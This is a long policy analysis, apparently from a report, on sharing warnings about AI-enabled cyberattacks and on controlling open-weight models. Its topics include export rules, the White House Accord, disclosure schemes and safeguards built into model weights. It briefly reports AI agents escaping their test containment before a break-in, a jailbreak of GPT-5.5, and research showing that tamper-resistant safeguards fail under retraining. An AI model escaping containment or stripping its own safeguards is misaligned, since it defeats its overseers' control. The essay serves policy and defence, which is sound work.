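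The attacks on Argentine health organisations, in which one group used both Claude and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, show why sharing warnings is difficult. Under the Forum's agreement, Anthropic could have given the other five members any account details or methods it had detected. But DeepSeek isn't a member, and if the group ran V4-Pro on its own machines, DeepSeek had no account to close. Publishing an attacker's methods, as CrowdStrike did, makes them available to every developer but also lets the attacker see what to change.

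### Developers' private channels to governments

Meserole told the House subcommittee that many frontier developers have voluntary one-to-one channels with the US government, including with CAISI. Britain's AISI also tests models before or around release. Its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, for example, quickly led OpenAI to update its safeguards. But a warning from AISI to OpenAI doesn't help other developers with the same weakness unless AISI or OpenAI passes it on.

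President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to add a voluntary route for reporting dangerous abilities. Developers can ask whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and the developer and government can choose those partners together.

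The order states that this part doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A developer that doesn't want to know the government's assessment can choose not to request it. Classified tests also make it harder for a hospital or an ally's security agency to learn what the government found.

### Gold Eagle and the industry bodies

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which organisations warn each other about attacks. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that the ISAC for American state and local governments is taking part in a trial with OpenAI. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, so they may need that help more than further warnings.

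The June order also created Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. It opened on 14 July under the Treasury, with help from CISA and the defence department. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes how the clearinghouse collects reports, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and sends selected flaws to VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University already ran this platform to tell software makers about flaws privately and coordinate repairs.

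Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source AI models, although White House cyber director Sean Cairncross didn't name them. Meta and Nvidia would be obvious candidates. Their participation would help with repairs, but it wouldn't bring in the Chinese companies whose models lead the open-weight field.

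Specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted that Gold Eagle would help much with finding flaws, because most researchers will keep reporting directly to the software's maintainers. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw more value in checking reports, merging duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected. This seems right, because maintainers already have thousands of Glasswing's reports waiting. Moussouris also warned that the Carnegie Mellon team lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could sit for weeks or months.

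Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor would rather restore staff and partnerships at CISA, which Congress gave the job of raising awareness of flaws. According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), CISA helps run Gold Eagle but had no visible part in the White House's next AI security project, a task force announced in October. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

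Gold Eagle is the closest thing the United States has to an AI-specific centre, but it deals with flaws, not with attackers or jailbreaks. The day after it opened, Hersman (2026) argued for a separate AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, was less sure that AI threats need new channels. He told CyberScoop that phishing with AI tools may turn out to be ordinary phishing, or different enough to need new ways of sharing information (*White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*).

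AI agents that break out of tests are a stronger reason to create a new way to share warnings, because there may be no faulty software to patch and no criminal to ban. In August, an alliance of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and near misses. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that SAFE would cover both open and proprietary systems, promptly notify affected organisations, and turn its findings into tests and guidance that anyone could reuse. No single company would control those findings.

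According to the complaint in the Hugging Face lawsuit, OpenAI's agents first escaped more than six weeks before the break-in. If OpenAI had understood the escape and reported it, other developers running similar tests could have checked their own containment in that time. A voluntary exchange of warnings can't ensure that a company does either.

### A legal protection that expires on 11 December

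American companies that share cyber threat data rely mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When its conditions are met, the law protects them from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims. It also exempts what they give the government from public records requests and lets them share documents without waiving legal privilege. The law firm Wiley notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the law covers sharing between companies as well as with the government.

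These protections have become unreliable. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, with brief gaps between some of them. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

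The main obstacle to a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any such renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years, and Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027. Until then, a company's lawyers can't promise that warnings will have the same protection from one month to the next.

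The law would leave gaps even if it were permanent. It protects the sharing of cyber threat information and defensive measures. An attacker's network address is a standard example of cyber threat information, but it is less certain that a jailbreak qualifies, and a finding that a new model writes good exploits doesn't describe an attack. K&L Gates also warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the government.

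Outside researchers have weaker protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But any administration can change that policy, and it doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

### Why companies keep warnings to themselves

Developers in the Forum are competitors, so antitrust law makes them cautious about sharing warnings. Regulators are unlikely to object if a developer tells a rival about a jailbreak, but they might if the two agree to delay a release. Export law raises similar doubts when the recipient is foreign. In June, the Commerce Department briefly barred even Anthropic's own foreign staff from the company's strongest models. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what both laws allow, and on when the public could obtain information that developers volunteer to the government.

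Developers probably withhold the most useful information because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. A developer that reports a serious failure creates evidence for a future plaintiff, and may look less safe than a rival that had the same failure and kept quiet. The Frontier Model Forum does not want voluntary sharing to trigger a legal duty to report, since companies would then share less.

Competitors can also benefit without contributing. Suppose finding a certain jailbreak takes $100,000 of testing, and fixing it saves each of the six members $40,000. Together they save $240,000, but no member would pay for the search on its own. This example exaggerates the problem for jailbreaks that a developer would look for anyway to protect its own model. Free-riding also discourages developers from searching for jailbreaks more than from sharing them, because passing on a known jailbreak costs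 very little.

Leaks are a more serious danger. A collection of working jailbreaks would be as useful to a criminal as to a developer, and a database of unpatched flaws would be even more valuable. Moussouris described VINCE as a place where thieves could "hit the bug jackpot". Splitting the data among several bodies would limit how much a thief could take at once, but it would also make duplicates harder to spot. Sharing a flaw only with the people who can repair it reduces the risk with fewer drawbacks.

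The least guarded developers are also missing from the Forum. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral are not members. A developer that publishes its weights could use a warning about a jailbreak when training its next model, but it can't repair the copies people already have. Such a developer would be more useful sending warnings than receiving them, because it knows before anyone else how capable its next release will be. Although Z.ai belonged to no warning channel, it gave defenders some notice by announcing GLM-5.3's hacking scores two weeks before it published the weights.

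### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system for making such warnings routine. They adapted it from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Their system would be used to report discoveries that an AI model can do something dangerous.

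1. A finder, such as the developer or an independent researcher, discovers the ability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator inside the US government, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", mainly government agencies organised into working groups, each with a lead agency.
4. The defenders respond before the public learns about the ability. Agencies can strengthen likely targets, the developer can reduce the immediate risk, and companies that rent out computing power can tighten security or cut off misuse.

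Under this system, Anthropic would have reported Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits before announcing the model on 7 April. A coordinator could then have alerted the agencies that deal with hospitals and water companies, while Anthropic gave access to the software makers it had picked for Glasswing. The warning wouldn't have come with access to the model, so a hospital would mostly have gained time to install updates and close forgotten accounts.

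The proposal depends on people agreeing which abilities are dangerous enough to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought current definitions were too vague. Developers may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator if they fear punishment, or report too little if they fear losing legal protection. Under the proposal, developers, agencies and outside experts would therefore agree on a common language for describing abilities and ranking their urgency.

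Parts of the system now exist. The June order gives developers a way to tell the government about a dangerous ability, and Gold Eagle sorts reports of flaws and passes them on. But the proposal also called for stronger reporting requirements, building on a duty to report in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Voluntary channels or a duty to report

Meserole argued for strengthening existing channels, saying that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. Meserole also wanted those channels to favour information people can act on over volume. The Frontier Model Forum warns that, under mandatory reporting, overly broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, short deadlines make reports unreliable, and a duty to report does not ensure that the recipient has enough staff to respond.

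These are good reasons to draft a reporting duty carefully, but weaker reasons not to have one. A voluntary channel depends on a company's willingness to report when it has the most reason to keep quiet. O'Brien and colleagues found several disincentives for different types of finders to report to government. The Forum's members would have to carry out any new duty, so their preference for voluntary channels is unsurprising.

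Whether a legal duty or a voluntary exchange works better depends on the kind of information. Dangerous abilities and serious incidents are fairly rare, and a report is still useful after a few days' delay, so a legal duty suits them. California and the EU already require large developers to report serious incidents. Account details and jailbreaks are more numerous and lose value quickly, so a fast voluntary exchange is likely to work better for them. The Forum is right that telling another developer about a jailbreak shouldn't by itself create a duty to report. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid an existing duty by sharing the facts with the Forum first.

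### Chatham House's proposal for middle powers

Most countries have no leading AI developer and can't impose such a duty on one. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), written on 3 June, considers two options for these "middle powers". They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or they can coordinate with one another. Chatham House prefers coordination, because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

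The plan has three parts:

- **Institutions.** An existing network for sharing information about AI risks, which includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, would also share warnings in a crisis and support response teams that work across borders.
- **Interests.** Countries would negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, using the companies' need for customers' trust and for stability.
- **Diplomacy.** Switzerland, Singapore or Britain would host private backchannels for an emergency, in case talks between the United States and China stall.

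Nine days later, the Commerce Department's order partly supported this argument by cutting off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models, whether or not their governments were close to Washington. But it also exposed a weakness in the plan. A bloc that had won over Anthropic would still have lost access, so middle powers would have to bargain with the US government as well as with the companies.

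Governments depend less on others' permission when they share warnings about open-weight models. For example, other governments testing GLM-5.3 would have needed to know about the three software settings that led to misleading results in the first run by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The network could start by exchanging findings of this kind, because doing so requires no access to a closed model and no agreement with its developer.

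## Reaching developers outside the voluntary arrangements

Governments can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, but testing gives them no influence over what the developer publishes next. The United States has relied mainly on voluntary promises for that influence. The most prominent set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers six companies, none of which made the open-weight models that were best at hacking in 2026.

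### What the Accord asks of six companies

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September. It is very short, under 400 words according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of controls:

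1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, in areas such as cybersecurity, and keep them from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed on some. Each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold its first board committee review by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

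The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Anthropic's chief executive said on the day of the signing that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

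The Accord also does little about criminals who use models to hack targets such as hospitals. The phrase "in unintended ways" fits AI agents that escape from a test, which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported in the months before. It fits less well when a model breaks into a network because a criminal told it to. None of the four layers limits the publication of weights, so Meta or Nvidia could pass its audit and publish a model that writes browser exploits without breaking any promise in the document.

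### Who is outside it

Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon sent senior figures to the White House lunch but didn't sign the accord. Both already have frontier safety frameworks, which makes the missing signatures less important. Microsoft has also agreed, along with Google and xAI, to let CAISI evaluate early versions of its models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

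The absence of Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral matters more because they all publish their models' weights. Audits at Anthropic have no effect on an attacker who can run GLM-5.3 at home. The idea for the Accord came from a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, but no Chinese company is a party to it.

In August, the White House and the large AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of new models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller American labs are unhappy that the framework's rules are secret. The secrecy makes the rules difficult for these labs to follow.

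Governments have several ways to influence developers that have made no voluntary commitments. In the earlier example of models A and B, these measures could make the unguarded model B less capable, give it better safeguards, or only delay a stronger version of it.

| Measure | Effect on the least guarded model |
|---|---|
| Controls on chips and remote computing | Delays stronger versions |
| Measures against distillation | Delay stronger versions |
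| Rules for cloud companies and hosting sites | Raise safeguards for attackers who rent computing, but not for those with their own machines |
| Procurement bans | No direct effect |
| Legal limits on publishing weights | Lower its ability if every leading country adopts them, and otherwise delay at most |
| Agreement with China | Could do any of the three, depending on the terms |

### Chips and the rule of 19 November

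The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers partly got around the restrictions by renting the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to avoid the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The interim final rule summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) requires anyone exporting advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres already providing such computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for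 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though not for most American buyers there. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the result as significantly more scrutiny of sales to data centres that rent to others.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100, an older but still powerful chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 units. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s in one data centre, or in several linked to work as one.

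That is plenty for running a model. GLM-5.2 needs eight high-end chips, so a Chinese company could run 94 copies without crossing the threshold. The same number of chips is less adequate for training a large model from scratch. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for every token. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its weights at a time, so training a model of the same design on, say, 30 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. 758 H100s running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed would need about four and a half months. A model four times the size would take about a year and a half.

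So the rule mainly delays new flagship models. It has less effect on further training of an existing model, which is how Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and none on models that people have already downloaded.

The early evidence fits this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a report based on unnamed sources, says Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. The model has about 3 trillion weights, and the new rule could delay its release into 2027. But on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of about 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets this smaller model match models three or four times as large.

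Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That would give defenders more time. If each new open-weight model is four months behind the best closed model at release, and closed models keep improving steadily, then with six months between releases it would be ten months behind when its successor arrives, and seven months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average lag would be ten months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months.

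Those three extra months depend on every leading open-weight developer slowing down. If Moonshot and Z.ai each release once a year but six months apart, the average goes back to seven months. Blocking one company has not been enough. The United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its export blacklist in January 2025, and Z.ai later published the two open-weight models that caused the most alarm in 2026. In the long run, the controls also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, which would leave Washington with less influence over them.

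### Measures against distillation

Closed developers can make their models harder to copy by policing their accounts, which needs no new law. This might be more effective than it seemed in the summer. One of The Business Times' sources said that GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective.

This account is hard to reconcile with Nathan Lambert's view that distillation does not explain GLM-5.3's progress. Both could be right if Z.ai could improve a finished model through its own training but needed answers from other developers' models to start training a much larger new one. The account also comes from a single anonymous source, and a company that is late with a product may prefer to blame its rivals' defences.

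Even if blocking copying has a real effect, it only delays a developer that relies on copying, which can instead pay people to write answers or build more of the automatically graded exercises that Z.ai already uses. The more closely a developer watches its customers for copying, the more honest heavy users it will question or cut off.

### Cloud companies and hosting sites

Most people who want to run GLM-5.3 don't own suitable hardware. The smallest compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, so a small criminal group is likely to rent chips. The Business Times put the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip at $7.19 per hour in late November, or about $58 per hour for eight. Renting is cheap, but it makes the attacker a customer of the company that supplies the chips.

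A government could require cloud companies to check who rents large amounts of computing, and require anyone who sells access to an open-weight model to filter requests as closed developers do. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 includes a weak version of the second requirement. Under it, the largest companies must pass a security review before offering the model to others.

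In the earlier example, model B completes an attack half the time and blocks nothing. If 70% of attackers have to use a host, and hosts block 80% of malicious requests, those attackers succeed 10% of the time and the rest still succeed 50%. The average success rate falls from 50% to 22%. These numbers are invented, but blocking by hosts is the only measure in the table that could improve the safeguards of a model that is already public.

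A host can filter requests only if it runs the model itself. A company that rents out bare machines doesn't see what its customers do with them, and inspecting their work would alarm the banks and hospitals that use the same service. Attackers can also rent machines in another country or use computers they have broken into. The share of attackers who depend on a host will fall as smaller models improve. GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, has less than half as many weights as the main model.

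Rules for download sites would achieve less. Hugging Face could ask for identification before a download, or a government could order it to remove a model. But anyone who has the weights can upload them elsewhere, and Alibaba runs a large Chinese site, ModelScope, that offers many of the same models. Removing a model within hours of its release might briefly keep it scarce, but removing it after 410,000 downloads would mostly inconvenience people who obey the law.

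### Procurement bans

A government can refuse to buy or use models from particular developers. Texas and Australia both barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly because they feared its app would send data to China. Such bans can reduce a developer's sales and hurt its reputation somewhat, which might persuade a developer that wants Western customers to publish a safety framework.

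Procurement restrictions on Chinese models don't affect attackers, who aren't bound by them, and can hurt defenders if drafted carelessly. The worry about data applies to a service hosted in China but not to model weights on a council's own computer. A council might need such a model if American ones refused to read its attack logs, as happened to Hugging Face. A more useful rule would make purchases conditional on the developer's conduct, such as independent testing before release, regardless of the developer's country.

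### Legal limits on publishing weights

The most direct measure would ban developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of hacking ability, or require them to get a licence first. Lawmakers could define that level using tests like ExploitBench, whose results have been fairly consistent between evaluators.

American policy has mostly gone the other way. In July 2024, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. The rule of 19 November formally abolished a January 2025 export control on model weights, though it had covered only closed models and officials had said they wouldn't enforce it. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

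A country can't keep out foreign models by limiting what its own developers publish. If Congress had banned the publication of models as capable as GLM-5.3, Meta and Nvidia would have had to comply, but Z.ai would have published GLM-5.3 anyway. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Saif Khan, who helped design American export controls, and the security researcher Niels Provos argue similarly that restricting American models without a plan for foreign equivalents doesn't slow the spread of such models and leaves American defenders worse equipped.

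The argument against a national limit is strong while the best open-weight models are Chinese. It would be weaker if an American company were about to publish a much more capable one, because a national limit would then keep the capability scarce until someone else caught up. A sensible limit would therefore apply only to models clearly more capable than those people can already download, and it would have to rise whenever a foreign developer published a better one.

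### What China requires and what its companies promise

Chinese law gives regulators considerable power over AI companies, but regulators have used it mainly on services offered to the public in China. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, lists automated cyberattacks among the dangers of AI, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

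A 2021 Chinese regulation on software vulnerabilities may matter more in practice. It requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and it forbids anyone to pass unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. eWeek reports that Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai can tell those projects' maintainers, but sending the unpatched flaws to the American clearinghouse Gold Eagle would probably break Chinese law. If a flaw affects a Chinese company's product, the state may learn of it before most users have a patch.

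The companies' promises are mostly general. In December 2024, seventeen of the companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, committed to test their models for risks and be open about what the models can do. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes these commitments. Z.ai's two-week delay in August went further than any of them, but Z.ai has not promised to repeat it.

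### An agreement with China

An agreement between the United States and China could reach developers that no American rule can. The most ambitious proposal comes from MIRI, a research institute that believes superintelligent AI could kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out a treaty that the two countries would sign first and others could join later. The treaty would limit the training of advanced models, restrict some research, and create a technical body to update its thresholds. If it worked, it would stop the least guarded models from becoming more capable.

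Verification is the main obstacle. MIRI itself says that software is considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons. Each government would have to trust that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model, and intelligence services want models that can hack.

A much narrower deal about publication would avoid most of this problem. The two countries could agree that developers will give both governments, say, 60 days' notice before publishing the weights of any model that scores above a certain level on hacking tests. Nobody would have to inspect a data centre, because everyone can see when a model appears on a download site. Such a deal would only delay the release of the least guarded model, but the delay would be reliable and defenders would know when it would end.

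China has some reason to want this, since criminals can use GLM-5.3 to attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. It also has reasons to refuse. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that open models could make Chinese AI more attractive to companies worldwide that want an alternative to expensive American systems. A delay that applied only to published weights would affect almost only Chinese developers, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

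### Building safeguards into the weights

These measures would matter less if developers could publish weights that stayed safe after people modified them. Researchers have tried two main approaches, and both work better for biology than for hacking.

The first approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats, then tried to teach them what had been removed. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. The filtering did no visible harm to their other abilities.

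That is the best published result of its kind, but the protection is modest. By the same rule of six operations per weight per token, the attempt took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could do in under nine hours. An attempt on a model as large as GLM-5.3 would take longer, but not long enough to stop a well-funded group. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

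Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology. Knowledge about a particular virus sits in a fairly small number of texts, but a model learns to find software flaws largely by learning to read and write code. A developer could filter out tutorials on writing exploits and still end up with a model that is good at hacking, as Z.ai found when GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits grew faster than it had expected. Filtering out enough code to prevent this would leave a model that few people wanted. Developers could at least avoid deliberately training this ability by leaving out exercises that reward working exploits, but that would also make the model less useful to defenders.

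The second approach, tamper-resistant training, teaches a model to keep its safeguards when someone retrains it. During training, the developer simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and rewards the model for withstanding them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their version held for hundreds of retraining steps. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the tests made such safeguards fail. Safeguards that resist only the attacks their designers anticipated are not much use in open-weight models, because attackers can make unlimited attempts in private.

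Staged release doesn't change the weights, but it can give the developer a chance to decide against publishing them. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). A bad result could have stopped the release, but the model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk, so the company went ahead.

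Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, the main example from 2026, protected the public for two weeks and had no such condition. Of the three methods, staged release is the only one that clearly suits hacking capabilities today, and it can only delay or prevent publication. No developer has yet shown how to publish a model that is very good at security work and keeps its safeguards once an attacker has a copy.

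### The case for publishing weights

Many people want developers to keep publishing their models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that a world full of open targets also needs "an open shield", Axios reported. Attackers can already study open-source software, so the volunteers who maintain it should have tools as good as the attackers' own.

Privacy is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. A small security team investigating a break-in works with stolen passwords, patients' records and details of its own weak points. With an open-weight model, it can do this work on its own machines, without applying and waiting for approval or letting an AI company keep its data. No one can switch the model off either, whereas Anthropic's customers had theirs switched off during the Commerce Department's order in June.

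Open models are also much cheaper. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A school district could examine its systems more than three times as often for the same money. The same seems to be true of security work. Axios cites separate evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Axios reports that it costs roughly half as much to run.

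Publication also allows independent checking. Much of what the public knows about GLM-5.3 comes from tests by CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Irregular and Epoch AI, none of which needed Z.ai's consent. Outsiders can test a restricted model like Mythos 5 only if Anthropic lets them, and the company can later change the model they tested. One security researcher told Axios in June that he uses the strongest models to understand what attackers will soon be able to do, and that he feared restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate it.

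If the only capable models were closed, a few companies and the government that regulates them would decide who in the world could defend themselves well against cyberattacks. A hospital in Brazil might reasonably prefer a somewhat riskier world in which it has its own copy of a capable model. The companies that argue most loudly against open models also sell closed ones, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

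These arguments are strong enough that a general ban on open weights would be a mistake, but they are weaker reasons to publish any particular model immediately. Defenders would still get most of the benefits after a delay of some months, whereas a developer that publishes too early can't take the weights back. Attackers are using the same tools as defenders. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

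The difference can make waiting worthwhile even when publishing looks good on average. A developer might see a 70% chance that its model will do $100 million of net good for the public and a 30% chance that it will do $150 million of net harm. Publishing now is worth $25 million on average. Waiting six months loses 30% of the benefit but lets the developer learn which case it is in and publish only if the model will do good. Waiting is therefore worth 70% of $70 million, or $49 million, on average.

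Waiting helps only if the developer would learn something and defenders would use the time. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a "limited window" in which hospitals, water treatment plants and others can strengthen their systems, but a delay is wasted if nobody installs updates during it. Waiting also helps much less if another company publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. In August 2026, no other developer had published weights as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3, so Z.ai had good reason to wait longer than two weeks. A developer publishing an equally capable model today has much less reason to wait, because GLM-5.3's weights are already public.
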